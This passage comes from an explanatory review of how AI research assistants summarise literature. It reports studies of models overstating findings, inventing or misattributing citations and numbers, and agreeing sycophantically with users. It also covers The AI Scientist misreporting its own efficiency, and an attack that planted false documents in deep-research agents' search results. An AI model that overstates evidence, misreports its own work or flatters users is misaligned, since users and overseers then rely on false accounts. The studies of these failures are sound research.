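| From past to present tense | Drinking coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats | Drinking coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
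| From description to advice | The findings have implications for government communicators | Government communicators should consider a more formal design |

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one after an ordinary request and after an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Ordinary request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
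|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models less faithful. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also had several models summarise 100 full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in these summaries as in those experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

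Peters and Chin-Yee use a strict standard. The change of tense in the coffee example would mislead few readers, and their study did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Other changes matter more, as in LLaMA's summary of a diabetes trial. The trial found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and did not mention the dose or the 26 weeks.

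Tests of newer models have had mixed results. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence. Asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 stated that no randomised trials existed, but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". In the Spanish plume test, 84 of the articles mentioned the plume only in passing. Codex classified 79% of these as substantial discussions of it, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%.

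In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of what machine learning papers contributed. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest. Restating what a paper claims to contribute is probably easier than judging how strong its evidence is. Comparisons between models and human writers also need care. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that many evaluations penalise any content from outside the source, although people more often add such content deliberately as context and models more often make it up.

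Sometimes the overstatement is already in the part of the paper that the assistant reads. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of each paper. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An assistant that could open only the abstract should therefore tell the user.

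A second model may edit such claims leniently. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated scientific conclusions and generic statements (such as "exercise improves memory") higher than laypeople or experts did.

### Citations that do not support their sentence

Confirming that an answer is correct doesn't verify its references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedic surgery exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source. Some of these references accompanied correct answers with otherwise sound reasoning.

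*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attributes unsupported citations partly to how assistants search. Many search tools convert each text into a list of numbers and retrieve the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the query. A paper that finds a treatment works and a paper that finds it doesn't will use similar words, so the tool may retrieve either one for the claim that it works. The paper argues that larger models cannot fix this. That seems too strong, because a model can read a passage before citing it, but a match in topic is clearly not enough to justify a citation.

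Quotations are easier to get right. Al Kalbani and colleagues also had the three tools fill in a table with a supporting quotation and page number for each article. Codex supplied 100 quotations and Claude Code 101, all word for word. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for 52 of the others. In its summary, it credited a published article with a sentence that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

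A citation can also support a false sentence. One of the summaries described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but by the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A user who opened one of those articles would find the claim confirmed, so catching this error takes knowledge of the field.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Most of the unsupported numbers in one set of AI-written papers were real results that had been misattributed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers in which agents reported their own experiments. Because the agents' files were public, annotators could trace 158 of 211 reported results to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files but described a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 appeared nowhere. After correcting for how they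 had sampled the numbers, the researchers found that misattribution accounted for 81% of the unsupported ones.

In one paper, a reported error of 0.045 was a standard deviation from another run. In another, the score of 0.9992 credited to the new method belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. A third paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match for that number was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

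Searching the files for each number hardly helps, because the misattributed numbers also appear there. This test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It also checks whether slightly different numbers would match just as well. Of the 85 results the program certified, annotators had traced 78 to the right source. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised far more of the properly sourced numbers than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among claims not used to tune the methods, the program and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct.

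A failed check is weak evidence that a number is wrong. The program certified only about a quarter of the results, but most of the uncertified ones still had a proper source (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A user who discarded every uncertified number would therefore lose more good results than bad ones.

An assistant that copies figures from published tables could make the same mistake, for instance by reporting a result for women over 70 as the result for all patients. The link beside a number should therefore show its row and column headings.

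### Disagreement that disappears

When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools where the literature agreed, all three overstated the agreement. NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus", although its instructions forbade calling anything consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

An agent can also base a conclusion on a single false document. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, built MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes credible-looking documents supporting false conclusions. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, each run with three models, on 100 research tasks. Adding one document raised the share of reports that reached the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Adding more made little difference, and the share peaked at 61.0% with three documents.

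Timing mattered much more. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were there from the start, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Documents that looked like academic papers were the most persuasive (61.0%) and social media posts the least (37.5%). The commercial system Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three.

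Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had all judged misleading. The agents' models could therefore recognise a false document when that was their only task, but they often failed to do so while writing a report. Telling one of the agents to verify its evidence, and having a second agent check the finished report, lowered the rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model.

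These figures show why a report should identify important claims that rest on a single source. The researchers designed the documents to mislead, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary reports reach false conclusions.

### Material that goes missing

A summary can leave out much more than the user intended without any sign of it. In *Thinking Through Signs*, de Souza, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) asked three AI systems to reduce three academic papers to 25% of their length, give or take 5%. The two systems that received only a plain request produced summaries of about 12% of the original length, including one of 7.7%, and neither mentioned the shortfall. The researchers found it by counting words with Voyant, an ordinary text-analysis program.

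The emphasis had shifted too. In one of the papers, words related to responsibility appeared 17% as often as words related to trust. In the two plain summaries, the figures were 60% and 31%. A reader of the first summary would probably overestimate how much the paper says about responsibility. De Souza and colleagues say the reader would take responsibility to be the paper's organising concept, but that goes too far, since words about trust were still more common.

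The third system, Claude, followed detailed instructions from a method called PEEL. Its summaries were 24.9% to 29.7% as long as the originals. The instructions made Claude label each passage that merged or shortened several sentences, and the researcher had to approve each one. Because only Claude received the instructions, the comparison doesn't show that it is better at summarising than the other two.

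*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* found that models reading papers on microbes and cancer omitted information more often than they invented it. Most of the omissions were differences in emphasis or detail. Many omissions are harmless, but the user can judge one only if she knows about it.

Other material never reaches the assistant. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had tools search for the 102 articles, Codex found 42 without a university login and 82 with one, while Claude Code found 15 without and 79 with. Gemini Deep Research reported 35 relevant articles but named only 16 of them, so nobody could check the other 19. A useful summary would list the sources the assistant could not open and those it read but left out.

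### Claim-level auditability step by step

Rasheed and colleagues propose that a reader should be able to trace every important claim in a report to the specific evidence for it. They call this claim-level auditability, and they require that checking a report take much less effort than producing it. An assistant can apply the idea in five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can be true or false separately. "The drugs lower the risk of dementia, as a trial confirmed" contains two.
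2. Link each claim to the exact passage or table entry it relies on.
3. Record whether the passage supports, qualifies or contradicts the claim.
4. Mark anything the model inferred for itself, and list the claims it used.
5. Where sources disagree, put the conflicting passages side by side.

Here is what the third and fourth steps would produce for some claims about the imaginary dementia studies used earlier.

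| Claim | Evidence shown to the user | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on GLP-1 drugs received 30% fewer dementia diagnoses | Results of the five observational studies | Supports |
| The drugs caused the difference | Patients on the drugs were younger and wealthier | Qualifies |
| A trial confirmed the benefit | 21 cases against 24, with no significant difference | Contradicts |
| A longer trial would help settle the question | The small number of cases in the existing trial | Model's inference |

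An assistant that built this table before writing would have good reason to drop the third claim.

Rasheed and colleagues also define four measures of how auditable a report is. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source. Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. If 54 of 60 claims have one link each, and 45 of the linked passages support their claims, coverage is 90% and soundness is 83%. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report shows, so a report that shows two of five conflicts scores 40%. To calculate this, someone has to know the literature well enough to find all five. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

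A model normally assigns the labels in the third step, and models make mistakes about whether a passage supports a claim, as Opus 5.5 did with misattributed numbers. A "supports" label therefore can't replace reading the passage.

Making a summary easy to check can also make it less insightful. Al Kalbani and colleagues required summaries to give a source and page for every claim, label findings and inferences separately, and end with a list of supporting and contradicting sources. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which summary, gave average scores of 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. For insight, one expert's averages were only 2.3 to 2.5, while the other's were 3.2 to 4.2. Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but never rewarded justified interpretations. Both experts also found the labels unclear. A designer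 could define "inference" with examples and explicitly ask the assistant to include inferences.

### Footnotes and activity logs

An ordinary footnote identifies a document, but the user still has to find the relevant passage. The footnote also usually doesn't show whether the document supports the whole sentence or only part of it.

An activity log records what an agent did, such as the searches it ran, the pages it opened and the code it executed. The log may show that the agent opened a paper, but not which claim relies on that paper. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist reported more efficient training, although its method needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. Independent evaluators had to spend hours reading code and logs to find out what had gone wrong. If the word "efficient" had linked to the measured computation and time, they could have found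 the problem much sooner.

Users still need logs to trace an agent's own numbers to the run that produced them, but logs were not released for most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined.

Rasheed and colleagues would also store the reasoning behind each claim. This is useful if it sets out an argument that the user can examine, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not match how it reached its answer. The mismatch matters less under Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification, because the user can still check whether the passage supports the claim.

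### Choosing what to check in an hour

Suppose a report on the dementia question contains 60 cited claims and the user has one hour to check them. Six claims, such as the number of cases in the trial, are central to the conclusion. Another 18 give other results, and 36 are background. For each claim, she rates the harm an error would do from 1 to 5, then multiplies that rating by one plus the number of other claims that depend on the claim. The values below are invented.

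| | Central claims | Other results | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Harm from an error | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claims that depend on each | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Importance of each claim | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Minutes to check, footnote only | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Minutes to check, linked passage | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Checking every claim would take 312 minutes with footnotes and 90 with linked passages, so she can't finish in an hour either way. The importance of all the claims adds up to 294. With footnotes, she has time for only the six central claims, which account for 150 of the 294, or 51%. With links, she can check the central claims in 18 minutes, the other results in another 36, and six background claims in the time left. Together, these account for 264 of the 294, or 90%. If she checked claims in random order with links, she would cover about 67% of the total importance on average.

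She can improve on this if some claims are more likely to be wrong than others. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *L* its importance and *t* the minutes needed to check it. She should start with the claims that have the highest value of

*pL*/*t*.

A central claim with a 5% chance of being wrong scores 0.05 × 25/3, or about 0.42. A less important figure from a crowded table, with a 25% chance of being wrong, scores 0.25 × 6/2, or 0.75, so she should check the figure first.

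Picking the six background claims at random makes sense. If 7 of the 36 were wrong, she would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one error, and finding one would be a reason to distrust the rest. For the central claims, she should read around the linked passage, since the assistant may have chosen a sentence that supports the claim and missed a limitation in the next paragraph.

The importance scores depend on knowing which claims rely on which. Footnotes don't record this, but the assistant can work it out from the list of claims behind each inference. The minutes are the least certain part of the example because Rasheed and colleagues propose timing experts as they check claims but report no timings of their own.

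### Links that nobody opens

Linked passages save time only for users who open them. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. Researchers probably check sources more often than people doing everyday searches. Some of Gautam and Choi's participants checked citation details, but checking a name or year is much less work than checking whether a passage supports a claim.

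Citations can make an answer more persuasive even when readers don't open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. More detailed labels could have a similar effect. De Souza and colleagues include a comparison in which Claude warns that the apparent rigour of its own labelled summaries might make readers overconfident about heavily compressed passages, but they did not test this.

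A designer can reduce this risk by not marking a claim as "verified" just because it has a link, and by showing which passages the user has opened. Links can be useful even if the user opens none of them, because a critic who doubts one of her claims can go straight to the evidence.

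## Stating confidence and disagreeing with the user

Users open few of the passages behind a summary, so they rely on its wording to judge which claims are solid. An assistant can give a verdict without claiming authority if it shows its reasons, and it can add an estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong. If it hedges everything to avoid seeming authoritative, it hides what its evidence shows, which leaves the user less informed and no more independent.

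### Unearned confidence and evasive hedging

The imaginary dementia trial used earlier found 21 cases among people taking a GLP-1 drug and 24 in the comparison group. Here is a summary with unearned confidence:

> The trial confirms that GLP-1 drugs protect against dementia.

And here is an evasive one:

> The relationship between GLP-1 drugs and dementia is complex, and readers should interpret these findings with caution.

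The second sentence isn't false, but it would fit almost any drug and any disease. A better summary is definite about what the trial can and can't establish:

> We can't tell from this trial whether GLP-1 drugs lower the risk of dementia. It had so few cases that its result fits anything from a 50% lower risk to a 50% higher one.

The user can check this range using the number of cases, and she learns that a larger trial could narrow it. Evasive hedging does more damage when the evidence is strong. If a trial ten times the size had found no benefit, an assistant that answered "more research is needed" would hide the result she most needs to know.

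### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that turn out true. About 90% of the claims that a well-calibrated assistant labels "90% likely" are true. Suppose two assistants each make 100 claims and sort them into the same three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True claims, first assistant | True claims, second assistant |
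|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The first assistant is perfectly calibrated. The second is overconfident, since only 85% of its "95%" claims and 65% of its "75%" claims are true. A common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its share of the claims. For the second assistant this is

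0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

Confidence labels should be well calibrated, but they also need to discriminate between true and false claims. The first assistant gets 78 claims right, so labelling every claim "78% likely" would give it a calibration error of zero, but the labels wouldn't help the user decide what to check. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher label than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. This is 0.76 for the first assistant's three bands and 0.5, the same as guessing, for the uniform label.

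A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" has the same defect as the uniform label, because it applies equally to all 100 claims. A user with time to check 20 claims would find 10 of the first assistant's 22 errors by checking the 20 in the lowest band. With only the disclaimer, she would have to pick 20 at random and would find four or five errors on average. A disclaimer may still help someone who doesn't know that these systems make mistakes. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) points out that users often accept wrong answers even though the major platforms all carry such warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which reports an experiment with a fixed disclaimer, acknowledges that the disclaimer's effect may not last in long-term use.

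Designers can get confidence figures by reading the probability the model gives each word, asking the model for a number, or repeating a question and checking whether the answers agree. None of these directly measures whether a claim is true. For example, a word can have a low probability because the model could have used a synonym. Designers therefore have to compare the figures with many claims already known to be true or false. If 38 out of 40 claims are true, that is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 84% to 99%, so 40 claims are barely enough to tell the two assistants apart.

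### What users infer from the wording

A model's internal confidence can be a fairly good guide to its reliability even when its answers don't convey that confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its word probabilities. On the measure of discrimination described above, the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

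Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure" lowered their confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't find a better one. Participants who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

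Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These rates are all multiples of four, so each probably rests on about 25 judgments, and chance may explain part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". Still, an assistant that picks such phrases for variety will mislead people. A few fixed phrases, each with a stated range of probabilities, would be safer.

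An earlier study, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people answer more accurately when an AI hedges. It gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half of the system's answers began with a hedge.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
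|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half began with wording like "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half began with wording like "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with unhedged answers. They also made people less willing to use the system, and one participant called it "very non-committal".

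The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more cautious in general, which improves accuracy when half the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. If those figures held for other systems, random hedging would lower people's accuracy overall once a system was right more than 8.4/(8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%, of the time. The estimates are too imprecise to take that threshold literally, but they show why an accurate assistant needs to hedge selectively.

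More detailed confidence information doesn't necessarily help either. Villavicencio and colleagues also used eight medical questions, and half the AI's answers were wrong. They showed 192 people either no confidence information, a confidence figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step in the reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing a figure for each step made people check less: they clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. None of the displays made people more accurate.

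The researchers suggest that people used the figures for each step to judge the answer's reliability without consulting outside sources. That would be reasonable if the figures were accurate, but models often report too much confidence in their wrong answers. A research assistant can reduce this risk by giving the reason for a doubt next to the relevant passage. With a note such as "Low confidence: this figure comes from a subgroup of 60 patients", the user knows what to check, whereas "62% confident" may only persuade her that someone has already checked. These experiments mostly tested laypeople on questions outside their expertise, and specialists may respond differently.

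### Sycophancy and the returning premise

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It undermines calibration because the assistant's stated confidence depends partly on what the user believes. Batista and Griffiths cite two measurements of it. Wang and colleagues found that when a user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named a wrong answer, models agreed 64% of the time on average, ranging from 47% to 95% across seven model families. Fanous and colleagues found that models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 15% of cases after the user disagreed. Both measurements are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

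In research, the danger is the loop described earlier, in which the assistant elaborates on a user's tentative premise and she then treats it as established. Batista and Griffiths also prove that if a group of users take the assistant's examples at face value, each grows more certain but the group's average belief doesn't change. Suppose that 100 researchers each think there is a 60% chance that GLP-1 drugs protect memory and a 40% chance that doctors avoid prescribing them to forgetful patients. Sixty of them ask about the first explanation and 40 about the second. If the assistant keeps supplying evidence that fits whichever explanation the researcher mentioned, 60 will end up nearly certain of the first and 40 nearly certain of the second. The average belief in the first explanation will still be 60%, whichever explanation is true. If the assistant had instead drawn evidence from the world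 without regard to the question, all 100 would have moved towards the truth.

Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that when a user asks for objections in the same conversation, the objections may remain constrained by the original premise. It is safer to ask in a new conversation that contains the data but not the user's interpretation.

An assistant can select evidence that agrees with the user in any tone, so making it less friendly won't solve the problem. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, 11.8% of people found the rule with a chatbot instructed to praise them, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary chatbot. That difference could be due to chance, but praise clearly wasn't the main obstacle. An assistant also shouldn't contradict the user on principle, because in the same puzzle, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses helped them less than random ones did.

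### Evidence from personal advice

The best-known experiments on sycophancy concern personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reported three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either an agreeable or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the agreeable one rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, which is one reason training on users' ratings can encourage sycophancy.

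In the other two experiments, people read prepared replies. Their judgments were much the same whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether they were told the reply came from a person or an AI. They often interpreted "neutral" replies as agreement. If researchers do the same, an assistant's noncommittal reply to a doubtful claim may strengthen the user's belief in it. But nobody in these experiments was doing research, where a user can often test a claim against data and may care more about being right than being reassured.

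An assistant can become more agreeable when it remembers things about a user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, describes a study in which 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each student's history. They adapted the ten scenarios from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

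| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full conversations | Change with a short memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

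For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information in it. Two models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the user, so erasing personal details may not be enough.

These results come from personal advice too. The study also covered explanations of political topics, which moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views. This finding may be a better guide to research assistance, since a literature assistant could infer which theory its user favours and choose its emphasis accordingly, but the study did not measure this.

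In *When Your AI Knows You Too Well*, an essay for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou recommend keeping a researcher's preferences about presentation separate from her beliefs. An assistant can usefully remember that she likes tables and works in the programming language R. If it also stores her guess that "GLP-1 drugs protect memory", it may later treat that guess as background fact. They suggest asking the same question in a conversation without memory and checking whether the sources, uncertainty or conclusions change along with the style. They report no test of this advice, but the comparison takes little effort, and a designer could add a button for it.

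### When to object and how to explain it

An assistant should object without being asked when a user's claim conflicts with the evidence and her conclusion or next step depends on that claim. It should object early if several later claims rest on the error. A wrong year in her private notes can wait, because she would learn to skip important objections if the assistant constantly raised minor ones. If she accepts the evidence but wants more of it before issuing a warning, the assistant should not correct her, because how much evidence to require is her value judgment.

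When the assistant disagrees with the user, it has to identify the conflict, show where to find the evidence, and name a result that would change its conclusion. If it says only "The literature doesn't support this," the user has nothing to test. It could instead cite a trial that found no difference and note that the trial excluded people over 70, so the user can open the source and investigate a possible weakness.

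The assistant also has to judge an argument separately from the person making it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports an experiment in which models rated identical arguments attributed to different groups. GPT-6 Sol gave a national security argument an average strength of 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil rights argument received 0.74 and 0.72. Loi accepts that who is speaking can matter when nobody can verify a claim directly. For example, a user's job at a clinic is a good reason to believe her report that the clinic changed how it records dementia. But if she argues that a trial was too short, her argument is equally strong whether she is a professor or a student.

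### When to hold a position

An assistant that never changes its mind is as useless as one that always gives in. How much a user's disagreement should count depends on whether she is more likely to disagree when the assistant is wrong. The odds that it is wrong should be multiplied by

P(she objects | it is wrong) / P(she objects | it is right).

Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in a conclusion, so the odds that the conclusion is wrong are 1 to 9. If a specialist objects to 60% of the assistant's wrong conclusions and 10% of its right ones, she is six times as likely to object when a conclusion is wrong. Her objection raises the odds to 6 to 9, so the assistant's confidence should fall to 60%. If another user objects to right and wrong conclusions equally often, her objection should not change the assistant's confidence.

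Someone who has objected once will usually object again whether or not she is right, so the ratio for her second objection is close to 1. An assistant will rarely know these rates exactly, but the calculation supports looking at the evidence again when a knowledgeable user first objects. Her third objection adds almost nothing unless it contains a new reason.

New data, a misread source, a calculation error or a change in the question can all justify a change in the assistant's position. When its position changes, the assistant should state the reason so that the user can verify it, as in "the table reports deaths, and I had read it as diagnoses". If it says only "You're right, I apologise", the user can't tell whether it is correcting an error or just giving in.

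### A researcher who insists on a refuted claim

Imagine that a later trial gives a GLP-1 drug to 10,000 people and a placebo to another 10,000. After five years there are 396 cases of dementia in the treated group and 400 in the comparison group. A researcher writing a grant application still insists that the drugs reduce the risk by 30%, as the observational studies suggested. The assistant might reply:

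> The five-year trial is strong evidence against a 30% reduction. A reduction that large would have left about 280 cases in the treated group, but there were 396. The observational studies may have found a gap because patients on the drugs were younger and wealthier. The trial could have missed a real benefit if many people stopped taking the drug, so I would check that first.

Allowing for chance, the trial's results are compatible with anything from a 14% reduction in risk to a 13% increase. The table shows how the assistant could respond if the researcher persists.

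| What she replies | Should the assistant's conclusion change? |
|---|---|
| "You're wrong, and this is the third time I've told you." | No. She has given no new reason. |
| "I've studied dementia for twenty years." | Not yet. The assistant can reread the trial and ask what she thinks it missed. |
| "The observational studies had 400,000 patients." | No. A larger sample reduces chance errors but doesn't make the groups comparable. |
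| "Six in ten of the treated patients stopped taking the drug within months." | Yes, if the trial's report confirms it. |
| "I meant people with a family history of dementia." | This is a different claim, and it stays open unless the trial reported results for that group. |

If she gives the fourth reply, the assistant should withdraw its claim that the trial counts strongly against her, although she still wouldn't have shown that the drug works. If the drug reduced the risk by 30% in the people who kept taking it and did nothing for the other six in ten, the reduction in the whole treated group would be only 12%, which the trial couldn't rule out.

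If she offers no new reason, the assistant can still help with the rest of the application without persuading her first. It can draft a sentence such as "Observational studies found 30% fewer diagnoses, but a five-year randomised trial found no difference." It should not write that the evidence establishes a 30% reduction, because the reviewers would be relying on a statement that the trial contradicts. She can still add that claim herself and defend it to the reviewers, so the assistant has no veto over her application. She will also know which result they are likely to raise.

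## Making the user stop and judge

Even a well-argued objection from the assistant achieves little if the user accepts or dismisses it without opening the trial. A checkpoint is meant to make her look at the trial before she decides. Hospitals use similar measures, such as checklists, "time-outs" before a diagnosis and rules that a doctor must first exclude an alternative. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick, automatic judgment at the moment of decision and push the person to reason. An AI research assistant can use five main kinds.

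| Intervention | In the dementia review | How a user can get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | She records her own conclusion before seeing the assistant's | She types any guess |
| Delayed display | The assistant's conclusion appears after 30 seconds | She checks her email |
| Evidence without a verdict | She sees the trial's figures and has to say what they show | She asks another chatbot |
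| Questions put to the user | "What else could explain the lower rate?" | She pastes the question back into the chat |
| Mandatory approval | The review stops until she approves the list of studies | She clicks "approve" |

Software can enforce each of these steps, but not the thinking that should go with it.

### The first tests of cognitive forcing

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing as a remedy for overreliance on AI. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. Others used one of three forcing designs. The first showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, the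 second showed it after they had made their own decision, which they could then revise, and the third showed it after a 30-second wait.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

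Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People caught more of the AI's errors but seem to have rejected more of its right answers too. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. These estimates are rough, but they show why a designer can't judge a checkpoint by overreliance alone. Even with forcing, people who saw a wrong suggestion did worse than people without AI.

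Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in how well they worked or how much people liked them. Across the whole experiment, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings could therefore reject the designs that best protect users from the AI's errors.

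Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with a high and a low "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mostly helped the high group, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups almost equally to find the right ingredient, raising the share who did from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. But when people also had to choose the best replacement, the high group improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's change from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. It was also the high group that liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

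### Later tests with language models

A language model's output is usually longer than a suggested ingredient, and an agent often begins with a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of each plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

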